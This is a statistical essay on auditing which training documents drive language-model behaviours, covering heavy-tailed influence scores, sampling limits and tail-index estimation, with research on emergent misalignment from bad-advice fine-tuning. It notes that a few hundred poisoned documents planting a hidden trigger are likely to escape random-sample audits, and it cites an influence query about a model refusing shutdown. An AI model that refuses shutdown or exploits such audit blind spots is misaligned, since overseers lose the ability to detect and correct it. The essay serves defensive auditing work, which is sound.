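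Straight-line fits of this kind can report too small an error. Clauset and colleagues tested one on 10,000 artificial values with a known exponent of 2.5. The estimate was 2.487, which is off by 0.013, but the fit reported an error of only 0.0003. Small differences between fitted slopes may therefore mean less than they seem to.

For the 35-billion-parameter model, the tails were slightly heavier for mathematical problems than for factual questions. Among questions the model answered correctly, the average slope was −0.36 for mathematical problems (a tail index of about 2.8) and −0.32 for factual questions (about 3.1). The researchers had expected the opposite, since a fact might come from the few documents that state it, while a general method of calculation should draw on many. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorizing it, which would spread the influence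 over many documents. Consistent with this, the answer to a factual question often appeared several times among the top 500 documents.

A heavier tail doesn't mean that individual documents have more influence. Per unit of information in the reply, the Command R models usually relied less on each document for mathematical problems than for factual questions. The influence of the top documents also varied much more between factual questions than between mathematical problems. The researchers infer that whether a random sample contains highly influential documents is more a matter of luck for facts than for reasoning. An auditor studying a behavior that depends on specific knowledge, such as a poison recipe, might face the same problem.

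The steepest slope was −0.45, a tail index of about 2.2, for a question about the line through the points (41, 23) and (18, 92). The most influential document for the answer was a page about a lunar eclipse seen from Kiribati in 1946, which had no apparent connection to the question. The researchers suspect noise in the scores. This was the only query with an unrelated document in first place, but irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's. The eclipse page alone can't explain the steep slope, because in a straight-line fit to 500 ranks, a top score that is ten times too high makes the slope steeper by only about 0.025. If noise is the explanation, it must have affected many of the high scores.

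The researchers also acknowledge that their sample of 5 million documents may have missed the most influential ones. If the models rely on text too rare to appear in the sample, every document in it would have comparatively little influence. The researchers consider this unlikely for several reasons. The top documents for mathematical problems were clearly relevant and often showed how to do the same kind of calculation. The same documents tended to influence different problems of the same type, while similar-looking questions that needed no calculation mostly didn't show this pattern. And a model is unlikely to depend on rare text for something as common as multiplying small numbers.

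These are good reasons to think that the models learned general procedures, but they don't limit how much influence an unseen document could have. A sample can contain thousands of relevant documents and still miss a much more influential one. The argument that relies on relevant text being common is also weaker for dangerous behaviors, since text that explains how to make a weapon is much rarer than text that explains multiplication.

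Influence in this study was less concentrated than in most of the results for the 22-billion-parameter model. The top 5 percent of documents accounted for about 20 percent of the positive influence, so the top 1 percent must have accounted for less than that. A pure power law with a tail index between 2.6 and 3.1 predicts 13 to 16 percent for the top 5 percent, somewhat below the measured share. Documents with scores near zero could explain the difference, as in the example above.

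How well the two scans agree depends on how one reads the exponents that Grosse and colleagues reported. They wrote that their other queries typically had infinite third or fourth moments, which under their rule means exponents of roughly 3 to 5. If these are density exponents, the tail indices are 2 to 4, which includes all the Command R averages, and the paperclip and shutdown queries would be exceptions with much heavier tails. If they are tail indices, most of the queries had lighter tails than the Command R models, and the three printed ones had only slightly heavier tails. The first reading is more plausible given the paper's evidence. It would also be worrying for auditors, because refusing to be shut down is closer to the behavior they care about than arithmetic is. But two or three queries are too few to show that risky behaviors have heavier tails in general.

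The documents at the top of a ranking differ from one model to another. Across the 36 prompts that the two Command R models had in common, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02. The highest was still only 0.19, for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in exactly the same way. The slopes, however, were similar in the two models, and Grosse and colleagues also found power-law tails in their smaller models. An auditor might therefore learn something about the likely shape of the tail from another model, but would have to search for the influential documents again.

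Both scans measured influence on particular replies. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how far each training sequence moved a model toward its final parameters. The researchers divided sampled sequences into five equal groups by how hard the text was to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth accounted for about 25 percent of the total influence, compared with the 20 percent expected if difficulty made no difference. This suggests that influence on the model as a whole may be fairly even, but the group averages could hide individual sequences with extreme influence, and the researchers had rescaled the scores in a way that reduces the differences.

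### Retraining on bad advice

The pretraining studies report estimated influence, and neither group retrained its large models without the top documents. Paulo and colleagues did retrain, on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned, meaning they were rated below 3 out of 9, compared with fewer than 5 percent before the fine-tuning.

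Removing a random 20 percent of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the 20 percent with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. So the examples differed in influence, even though all of them contained bad advice. One of the most influential was a suggestion to explain an employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential was a recommendation that an experienced software engineer take a beginners' course, which is unhelpful but not outrageous.

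These changes can't be converted into shares of influence, because the misalignment rate evidently doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of bad advice. A random 5 percent of the data produced a slightly higher rate than the full dataset. When some examples are removed, the rest can teach the model nearly the same thing. Since the drop from 45 to 40 percent is a ninth of the original rate, such a conversion would credit the top fifth of the examples with only a ninth of the influence, and a random fifth with none.

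The researchers also trained models on small selections of the data. One selection of 5 percent, about 295 examples, produced a misalignment rate of 60 percent, while another of the same size produced only 20 percent. When they repeated the examples to keep the amount of training constant, the top 1 percent (59 examples) recovered most of the effect of the full dataset, and the bottom 1 percent had almost none. A few dozen examples were therefore enough to cause most of the misalignment, but they weren't necessary, because the model also became misaligned without them. An auditor who hopes to fix a model by deleting a few documents needs to know whether the behavior would persist without them, which experiments with small selections can't show.

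Paulo and colleagues found that influence varied gradually across the whole dataset, not just among a few examples at either extreme. They sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top group than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the bottom group. Between these groups, the rate mostly fell as influence decreased, with some exceptions.

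A gradient across ten groups is compatible with either a light or a heavy tail, because the average effect of the 590 examples in each group reveals little about the strongest one. Grosse and colleagues estimated their exponents from the top 0.01 percent, which would be less than one example in a dataset of this size.

### Larger effects in mixed data

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects with similar methods. The researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, covering extreme opinions, insecure computer code, bad medical advice and faulty mathematics. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmful or wrong, and the other half were normal. Another language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic the models' answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered these ratings substantially for every dataset.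 Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a model much more "evil" than one trained on the full dataset. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

The tenfold increase looks large mainly because the starting point was so low. In absolute terms, it is about 9 points. The misalignment rate rose by a similar amount, 10 points, when Paulo and colleagues removed the least influential bad advice, although the two scales measure different things. The studies also used different models and test questions, so some of the gap between their results may not come from the data.

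The rest is most likely due to the mix of harmful and normal examples. Suppose a dataset has 500 of each, and a score ranks every harmful example above every normal one. Removing the top 20 percent leaves 300 harmful examples out of 800, so the harmful fraction falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. Removing the top half leaves no harmful examples, and training on only the top 20 percent raises the harmful fraction to 100 percent. In a dataset made up entirely of bad advice, the fraction stays at 100 percent whatever the researchers remove, so only differences between pieces of bad advice can have an effect.

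Paulo and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. Training on the least influential 20 percent of the mixture produced no misalignment, whereas even the least influential examples in the dataset of pure bad advice made the model misaligned. About 96 percent of the examples at the top of the mixture's influence ranking were bad advice, and about the same share at the bottom were good advice. The ranking therefore mostly separated the two kinds of advice, which it could not do in a dataset with only one kind.

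A pretraining corpus resembles the mixtures more than the dataset of pure bad advice, and the text that drives a harmful behavior probably makes up far less than half of it. If 1 percent of documents pushed equally toward a behavior and the rest had no effect, the top 1 percent would hold all of the influence, even with no heavy tail within that group. An auditor would then find those documents by recognizing a type of text, and removing only a few of them would achieve little. An auditor who reports that the top 1 percent hold half of the influence should therefore also report how unequal the scores are within that group.

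Kowal and colleagues also studied a real dataset of conversations between volunteers, in which about 2 to 3 percent of the entries are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a model's "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67. They then used a simple filter to select the 5 percent of examples that looked safest based on the model's internal activations. Training on only these examples gave the same test score of 67 but an "evil" rating of only 0.8. The toxic entries may have caused most of the original increase, but training on so much less data could also have lowered the rating by itself.

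## What a random sample of documents can miss

An auditor may score a random sample to find at least one of a small group of special documents, such as planted ones, or to estimate the total positive influence in the corpus. The chance of finding a special document depends only on how many there are and how much of the corpus the auditor scores. The accuracy of the estimated total also depends on the tail of the influence distribution, because a few unseen high-influence documents can make the estimate badly wrong.

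### Finding one of k documents

Suppose that k of the N documents in a corpus are special and the auditor scores n documents at random. Each special document has a probability of n/N of entering the sample, so the probability that the sample misses all of them is

(1 − n/N)^k

This treats the k documents as independent, which is accurate enough when k is tiny compared with the corpus. In the running example, n/N is 0.005. In published poisoning experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. With k = 250, the sample misses all of them with probability 0.995^250, or about 29 percent. It misses all of ten special documents about 95 percent of the time, and a single one 99.5 percent of the time.

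If the corpus contains k documents that influence the behavior, an auditor must score a random fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of it to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. The fraction is about 1.2 percent for 250 documents, 26 percent for ten and 95 percent for one. If scoring the whole corpus costs $10 million, these samples cost about $120,000, $2.6 million and $9.5 million. Random sampling is therefore reasonable when there are hundreds of such documents but impractical when there is only one. An auditor who has some idea of what the documents look like can improve the odds by sampling likely candidates more heavily.

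The formula also assumes that the auditor draws documents one at a time. Large corpora are stored in files of many documents each, so an auditor may be tempted to draw whole files instead. If all 250 special documents are in the same file, an auditor who scores one file in 200 will miss them 99.5 percent of the time.

### When the sample contains no special documents

If a fraction p of the corpus is special, the probability that n random draws all miss is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so after n draws without a hit, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n (the rule of three). For 5 million draws, 3/n is 0.6 per million, or about 600 documents in the corpus. Even if the sample contains no special documents, the corpus could still contain more than twice as many planted documents as the poisoning experiments needed.

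A single hit doesn't settle the number either. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 5 special documents to about 1,100.

The same reasoning applies to the most influential documents, whatever the shape of the tail. A random sample of one document in 200 has a 5 percent chance of missing all 600 of the corpus's most influential documents. So the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 600 documents outrank the highest-scoring one in the sample. On average, as before, about 200 documents outrank it, and in half of audits fewer than about 140 do.

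These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every special document in the sample. If the scoring method flags only half of them, the chance of missing all 250 rises from 29 to about 53 percent, and a clean sample is consistent with up to 1,200 special documents instead of 600. Errors that affect every document of a certain kind are worse, because a larger sample does not correct them. For example, the influence scores of Grosse and colleagues leave out the attention layers, so a document that affects the model only through those layers would look harmless.

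### Scaling up the sample total

To estimate total positive influence, the auditor scales up the sample total, as in the corpus of 1,000 documents:

estimated total = (N/n) × sum of the positive scores in the sample

The estimate is unbiased however influence is distributed among the documents, because each document in the running example has a 1 in 200 chance of being sampled and counts 200 times if it is.

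As in that small corpus, the estimate can still be too low in most audits. Suppose that 100 exceptional documents share half of the total influence equally, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest of the corpus. In about 61 percent of audits, the sample contains none of the 100, and the estimate is half the true total. In about 30 percent, the sample contains one, and the estimate is one and a half times the true total. With two, the estimate is two and a half times the true total.

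The usual error bar can fail to show how uncertain the estimate is. The true standard error is 71 percent of the total, but when the sample contains none of the 100 documents, all its scores are the same, so the calculated standard error is zero.

Under a power law, the errors are less extreme but still lopsided. Taleb notes that 92 percent of observations from the "80/20" power law are below the true mean. Averaging millions of observations reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. If one power law covers all the influences in the running example, the limiting distribution of power-law sums implies that the estimate is too low in roughly 73 percent of audits when the tail index is 1.28 and 80 percent when it is 1.1.

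When the estimate is far too high, a single document is usually responsible. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, use a standard result for power laws with a finite mean: the chance that the sample average exceeds the true average by Δ is approximately

n × P(X > nΔ)

The chance of an overestimate of a given size is the chance that the sample contains one value large enough to cause the whole excess. It falls slowly as the sample grows. Scoring ten times as many documents about halves it when the tail index is 1.28, and lowers it by about a fifth when the index is 1.1.

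### How many documents an accurate total needs

When the variance is finite, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many documents. For a tail index a between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly. Taleb shows that the typical deviation of a sum of n values from its expected value then grows in proportion to n^(1/a). Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which is proportional to

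n^(−(1 − 1/a))

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(a/(a − 1)) times as many documents. The table gives this factor for the three tail indices implied by the exponents Grosse and colleagues reported, if those are density exponents. If they are tail indices instead, all three are above 2 and the first row applies.

| Tail index | Error shrinks as | Sample needed to halve the error | Sample needed to cut it to a tenth |
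|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 (finite variance) | n^(−0.5) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.57 | n^(−0.36) | about 7 times | about 570 times |
| 1.28 | n^(−0.22) | about 24 times | about 37,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

In the running example, halving the error at an index of 1.28 means scoring about 120 million documents, which would cost $1.2 million instead of $50,000. At an index of 1.1, the formula gives a sample of 10 billion documents, ten times as many as the corpus contains. The formula doesn't apply to a sample that large, because scoring the whole corpus gives the exact total, but it does show that no affordable increase in the sample would help much.

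An estimate that improves slowly with sample size can still have a small error. If one power law covers every document in the running example, the estimated total is off by an average of about 4 percent at an index of 1.28 and about 40 percent at 1.1. But if only one document in 1,000 has any real influence on the reply, the sample contains about 5,000 influential documents instead of 5 million, and the average error at 1.28 rises to about 20 percent.

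Finite variance doesn't guarantee an accurate total either, because the square-root rule sometimes holds only for very large samples. Taleb calculates that it takes 543 observations from a one-sided power law with a tail index of 3 to get an average as stable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. The average tail indices in the scans of Cohere's Command R models were between 2.6 and 3.1.

### Influence has an upper limit

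One objection to these calculations is that a real corpus cannot have infinite variance, because it contains finitely many documents, each with limited influence. For example, if a model gives a reply with a probability of one in a billion, no document can raise the log-probability of that reply by more than about 21, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The variance must then be finite, so the ordinary square-root rule should eventually apply.

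The objection is correct, but "eventually" may require a larger sample than the auditor can examine. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, studied power laws with a tail index below 2 and a cap on the largest values. They found that the cap's effect depends on how many values in the sample would be expected to exceed it if there were no cap. When that number is close to zero, sums behave as if the cap didn't exist, and when it is large, they follow a bell curve and the usual error bars work.

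Suppose the highest score in the running example is 0.1, the tail index is 1.28 and the cap is 21. The cap is 210 times the highest score, so the expected number of sampled documents beyond it is about 210^(−1.28), or 0.001. The sample total therefore behaves almost exactly as it would if influence had no limit.

The finite size of the corpus doesn't help either. The largest influence among a billion documents is also a kind of cap, but under a power law only about one value in a billion would exceed it, so a sample of 5 million would contain an average of 0.005 such values. This cap begins to matter only when the auditor scores a large part of the corpus.

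The objection would be a good one if the cap were much lower. If influence could not exceed 0.01, say, and the power law would otherwise have put hundreds of sampled documents above that value, their scores would bunch just below the cap. If the scoring method didn't cause the bunching, it gives an auditor some reason to trust an ordinary error bar. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky also propose formal tests for deciding which case applies. But a test can only detect a cap that affects the sample, so it can't rule out a separate group of much stronger documents that the sample missed.

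### What robust averages can repair

An auditor could multiply N by an average that is less sensitive to extreme values, instead of scaling up the ordinary sample total. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, review the main averages of this kind. One of them, the median of means, splits the sample into blocks at random, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. For 95 percent confidence, their theorem for infinite variance uses 30 blocks, each with about 167,000 documents in the running example. One gigantic score can distort the average of its own block, but it has little effect on the median of all 30 averages.

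The median of means has the clearest advantage over the ordinary average when the auditor needs very high confidence. If the auditor knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the ordinary average at 99.99 percent confidence is an error of at most 100 standard errors, compared with about 17 for the median of means. At 95 percent confidence, the ordinary average has the better guarantee, at about 4.5 standard errors compared with about 10. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

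A trimmed mean limits the effect of extreme values directly. In the version that Lugosi and Mendelson analyze, half of the sample is used to set an upper and a lower cutoff, and any value in the other half beyond a cutoff is replaced by that cutoff. For 95 percent confidence in the running example, this lowers about the 27 highest scores in 2.5 million to the upper cutoff. Under a pure power law, lowering those scores removes about 6 percent of the total on average at a tail index of 1.28 and about a third at 1.1.

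Taleb objects that a robust statistic, which hardly changes after an extreme event, may be stable only because it is uninformative. This objection is stronger for an audit than for many other uses. A robust average such as the trimmed mean suits a researcher who suspects that the highest scores are mistakes, and some influence scores probably are. But if the highest scores are genuine, the trimmed mean discards part of what the auditor is trying to measure.

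In the corpus where 100 documents hold half of the influence, the median of means gives half the true total in almost every audit. The sample usually contains at most one of those documents, so at least 29 of the 30 block averages reflect only the other documents. The ordinary estimate is right on average only because of occasional overestimates, which the median of means removes.

Robust averages don't improve the rates in the table either. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) explains that the median of means already achieves the best possible rate for infinite variance, and that the auditor doesn't need to know the tail index to use it. Better estimators reduce the error by a constant factor but can't make it shrink faster as the sample grows. *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues,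 2020) likewise concludes that no estimator can provide confidence intervals like those for a bell curve when the variance is infinite.

### Why an upper limit needs an assumption

Lugosi and Mendelson's proof for the finite-variance case, which they extend to infinite variance, shows why no estimator can avoid the problem. It compares two distributions that nearly always produce zero, but in rare cases one produces a large positive value and the other an equally large negative value. Samples that contain only zeros are identical, so any estimator gives the same answer for both distributions and must be wrong about at least one.

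If two corpora are identical except that one contains 100 exceptional documents, 61 percent of audits of that corpus will sample none of them, and the auditor will be unable to tell which corpus the sample came from. When a sample contains no exceptional documents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 600 on the number in the corpus. Each could have any amount of influence, however, so the sample alone sets no upper limit on their total influence.

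A random sample can set a lower limit on influence. Van Parys and Zwart (2025) study an estimator for quantities that can't be negative, such as positive influence. The estimate is the lowest mean among all distributions sufficiently close to the observed data. The true mean is rarely below this estimate, even if the auditor knows nothing about the tail. An auditor could use it to show that a behavior has at least a certain amount of support in the corpus. To show that unseen documents contribute little, the auditor would need an upper limit, which requires an assumption about the tail.

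Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, work out what such an assumption must require. They study a learner who repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. A run of small rewards may come from a poor option or from an excellent one whose rare large rewards haven't appeared yet. Their condition is that the part of the average that comes from events too rare for the sample to contain must be no larger than a fixed multiple of the standard error calculated from the rest of the data. The learner can then widen its error bars by that multiple. If the best option violates the condition, a learner that tries seemingly poor options only a limited number of times can neglect it for a very long time.

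For a pure power law, the hidden part is about 3.4 standard errors when the tail index is 1.28 and about 10 when it is 1.1. The usual error bar of two standard errors is too short in both cases, but an auditor who knew the index could correct it. For the 100 exceptional documents, no multiple of the standard error is large enough, because the ordinary documents all have the same influence and so their standard error is zero.

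*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) studies the same kind of learning problem but assumes that the user can supply an upper limit on the average of some power of the values, such as their squares. Its truncated mean uses that limit to set a cutoff, which rises as more data come in, and leaves out any value above it. For document influence, that average depends heavily on the most influential documents in the corpus, which the auditor hasn't seen.

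Taleb recommends plug-in estimation, which means estimating the tail index a first and then calculating the mean from it. For a pure power law with minimum value L, the mean is L × a/(a − 1). The rates in the table don't limit this method, because they allow for every distribution with the same degree of heaviness, while plug-in estimation assumes a particular shape. If that shape is right, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of documents used to fit the tail. But the result is very sensitive to the index when the tail is heavy. Lowering a from 1.28 to 1.1 raises the mean from about 4.6 to 11 times the minimum.

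## Estimating how heavy the tail is

Plug-in estimation is only as accurate as the estimate of the tail index a, and almost all the information about a comes from the highest scores. The auditor must decide how many of those scores to use and what kind of curve to fit.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, describes the values above a high threshold u. Under broad conditions, the amount by which they exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

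P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index a = 1/ξ, so a tail index of 1.28 corresponds to ξ = 0.78. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and falls faster than any power law. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit.

Generalized Pareto curves fit the tails of so many distributions because, for most distributions, the excesses above a threshold settle into a fixed shape as the threshold rises, once they are rescaled to a common size. That shape must stay the same when the threshold rises further, and the generalized Pareto curves are the only smooth ones that do. In a pure power law with an index of 1.28, for example, 41 percent of the values above any threshold are more than twice that threshold. The theorem does not apply when the excesses never settle into a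 fixed shape, as with some tails that fall more slowly than any power law.

The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) fitted the distribution to 10 million values from the top tenth of a bell curve. The shape should approach zero as the threshold rises, but the fit gave −0.12, and a fit to the top hundredth still gave −0.09. The fitted curves nevertheless matched the true values closely down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. A fitted shape can therefore describe the tail well near the data but be wrong further out.

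### The Hill estimator

If the scores above the threshold follow a pure power law, the auditor can use a simpler method, the Hill estimator. For k scores x₁ to x_k above a threshold u, it is

a ≈ k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

It works because in a power law the logarithm of x/u averages 1/a. Suppose the six highest scores in a small audit are 0.080, 0.035, 0.020, 0.015, 0.012 and 0.010. The lowest is the threshold u, which leaves k = 5 scores above it.

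1. Divide the other five scores by the threshold, which gives 8, 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2.
2. Take natural logarithms: 2.08, 1.25, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18. They add up to 4.61.
3. Divide k by the sum: 5/4.61 = 1.08.

The logarithms keep a single extreme score from dominating the estimate. If the highest score were 0.8 instead of 0.08, the sum of the six scores would be five times as large, but the estimated index would fall only from 1.08 to 0.72. With 500 scores, the same tenfold increase in the highest score would lower an estimate of 1.28 to 1.27.

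The standard error is about a/√k. For the five scores it is 0.48, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.0, which includes tails with an infinite mean and tails with a barely finite variance. The estimate is also too high on average, by 25 percent when k is 5 and 0.2 percent when k is 500. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 scores.

With k = 500 scores above the threshold and an estimated index of 1.28, the standard error is about 0.06 and the 95 percent interval runs from 1.17 to 1.39. To estimate the index to within 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs 1.96/√k = 0.1, or roughly 400 scores above the threshold. Getting within 5 percent takes about 1,500. Both counts are the same for every tail index.

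The formula doesn't include the size of the whole sample, so an auditor who scores 5 million documents and fits the tail to 500 of them gets the precision of a sample of 500. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) describes the same pattern for machine-learning methods that learn from extreme data. The error bounds for these methods typically shrink with the square root of the number of observations that count as extreme.

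Fitting the full generalized Pareto distribution gives a less precise estimate of the tail index than the Hill estimator does, because the auditor has to estimate the scale as well as the shape. The standard error is about a(a + 1)/√k, where a is the tail index. At an index of 1.28 and k = 500, this is 0.13, more than twice the Hill estimator's, and matching the Hill estimator's precision would take about five times as many scores. But the auditor doesn't have to assume that the tail is a pure power law from the threshold upward, and can learn from the fit that it isn't a power law at all.

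### A low threshold brings bias, a high one variance

Suppose that 5,000 of the 5 million scored documents have real influence on a reply, and that the chance of one of them exceeding x is (1 + x/c)^(−1.28). Far above c, this is almost exactly a power law with an index of 1.28. Closer to c, the curve is flatter. The Hill estimator would give roughly these results:

| Threshold | Scores above it | Typical estimate of a | Reported standard error |
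|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2,060 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 10c | 230 | 1.21 | 0.08 |
| 100c | 14 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The lowest threshold gives the smallest standard error but the worst estimate, which implies an infinite mean and has a confidence interval far from the true index. The highest threshold removes nearly all the bias, but its confidence interval still runs from about 0.6 to 2.0. A generalized Pareto fit to the 2,060 scores would do much better, with a typical estimate of 1.28 and a standard error of 0.06, but only because this invented curve is a generalized Pareto distribution.

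Real data almost never have a point beyond which the tail follows a power law exactly. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) adds that the best compromise between bias and variance depends on the estimator and on the purpose of the analysis. An auditor who wants to know whether the tail index is above or below 2 can accept more bias than one who will use the index to calculate a total.

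Taking a fixed percentage of the scores is a poor rule. Belzile and Davison explain that the fraction should shrink as the sample grows, so that a larger sample reduces both bias and variance. Under a common assumption about how quickly the bias fades, the best number of scores grows as the two-thirds power of the sample size. If an auditor scored 50 million documents instead of 5 million, 500 scores would become about 2,300, rather than the 5,000 that a fixed percentage would give. This scaling doesn't show whether 500 was a good number to begin with. Clauset and colleagues mention two conventions from finance, using the largest √n observations or the largest tenth, which would give about 2,200 and 500,000 scores in the running example.

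### How plots and tests mislead

A Hill plot shows how the estimated index changes with k, the number of top scores used. The auditor looks for a flat stretch, where the choice of threshold hardly matters, and reads the index there. But neighboring estimates share almost all of their data, so the line can wander or stay level by chance. Plotting the estimates against the logarithm of k makes those at the highest thresholds easier to see. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) cites a proof that a version of this plot is more accurate when the tail isn't strictly a power law.

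A Hill plot can also level off at the wrong tail index. Belzile and Davison studied 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. The Hill plot looked stable at a tail index of about 3 for roughly the 150 largest totals. Generalized Pareto fits to the same data, using thresholds chosen by 14 rules, gave indices from about 4 to 14.

A more formal approach is to lower the threshold step by step until a goodness-of-fit test rejects the model. Most tails depart from a power law gradually, so the test tends to reject the model only after the auditor has included many scores that bias the estimate. The auditor also runs many tests on overlapping data, which makes the usual corrections for repeated testing unreliable. Choosing the threshold with the highest p-value doesn't solve the problem, because this rule would pick a threshold at random if the model were exactly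 right at all of them.

### Automatic rules disagree

Clauset and colleagues proposed a widely used rule for choosing the threshold without relying on the auditor's judgment. For each candidate threshold, software fits a power law and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The rule selects the threshold with the smallest such gap. In their simulations, it worked well when about 1,000 or more observations followed the power law, twice as many as the running example uses.

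The rule can discard useful data even under ideal conditions. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, applied it to data that followed a power law throughout, so the best choice was to keep every observation. In about a quarter of large samples, the rule discarded more than a quarter of the data, and in 8 percent it discarded more than half. The variance of the estimated index was 88 percent larger than it would have been with all the data, which is equivalent to losing nearly half of the observations. Confidence intervals that ignored the selection of the threshold missed the true index more than 8 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

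Other rules have similar problems. *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (2015) proves that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the data determine the threshold. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) notes that one existing method sometimes fails to converge and that another is sensitive to the list of candidate thresholds the user supplies.

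The choice of rule can matter more than the standard error. Belzile and Davison applied 21 rules, nearly all based on the Hill estimator, to the Padua rainfall. The estimated shapes ranged from 0.20 to 0.51 (tail indices from 5 down to 2), and the predicted once-in-a-century daily rainfall from 48 to 348 millimeters. With generalized Pareto fits, the 14 rules gave predictions between 108 and 125 millimeters. Their shapes also varied widely, but differences in the estimated scale partly offset this.

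The generalized Pareto fit isn't always the best choice. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, no rule was best for every distribution, and maximum likelihood fits of the generalized Pareto became less accurate when the shape was 0.5 or more. They regard such tails as rare in practice, but a shape of 0.5 is a tail index of 2, and three queries have a tail index below 2 under the more plausible reading of the exponents that Grosse and colleagues published.

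Resampling doesn't fully measure the uncertainty. In a standard bootstrap, the auditor draws new samples from the existing scores, repeats the fit on each one and uses the spread of the results as an error bar. If the threshold for including scores in the fit is too low, every repetition has nearly the same bias, so the spread doesn't reflect it. The auditor can learn more by reporting the estimate from fits to the largest 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scores, for example. If the estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the power law probably doesn't hold over the whole range.

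### A lognormal can pass for a power law

A few hundred scores are rarely enough to distinguish a power law from a lognormal, whose tail eventually falls faster. If document influence were lognormal and its natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 3.26, the Hill estimate from the 500 highest of 5 million scores would typically be 1.28, the same as for a power law with an index of 1.28.

The highest score in the sample does little to distinguish the lognormal from the power law. It would be about 80 times the threshold under the lognormal and about 130 times under the power law, but it varies widely by chance. In 80 percent of power-law samples, it would fall between 67 and 750 times the threshold, a range that includes the lognormal figure. The difference is larger in the corpus of a billion documents, where the highest score would be about 1,700 times the threshold under the lognormal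 and about 8,000 times under the power law.

A rough calculation suggests that an auditor would need a few thousand scores this far out in the tail to tell these two distributions apart reliably. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) reports a test that correctly rejected the power law for simulated lognormal data once the sample had more than about 300 values. But those values came from roughly the top tenth of the distribution, where a lognormal curves more sharply than in the top 0.01 percent.

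The wrong model may still predict accurately over a short extrapolation. When Belzile and Davison fitted generalized Pareto distributions to lognormal data, the fitted shape parameter was between 0.22 and 0.28, although its theoretical limit is zero. These fits predicted, to within 3 percent, the value that one observation in 1,000 exceeds. Setting the shape to zero instead gave predictions 13 to 50 percent too low. But the fitted shape fell as the threshold rose, so a fit made at one level overestimates the tail much further out. This is a problem for the auditor in the running example, who has to extrapolate from the top one in 10,000 to the top one in a billion.

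### A cutoff beyond the highest score

A truncated power law follows a power law up to some level and then falls off quickly. As with any cap on influence, we can't detect a cutoff above the highest score in the sample. Suppose the tail index is 1.28 and influence never exceeds 1,000 times the threshold. Without the cutoff, we would expect 0.07 scores above that level in the sample and about 14 in the whole corpus. Extrapolating from the sample without accounting for the cutoff would therefore predict about 14 extremely influential documents that don't exist.

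Cutoffs are common in other fields. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws, from city populations to book sales. For almost a dozen, a power law with a cutoff fitted clearly better than a pure one.

### Why passing a test is weak support

In the same 24 datasets, the pure power law passed the goodness-of-fit test 17 times, but the researchers found the evidence for it truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law failed the goodness-of-fit test there too.

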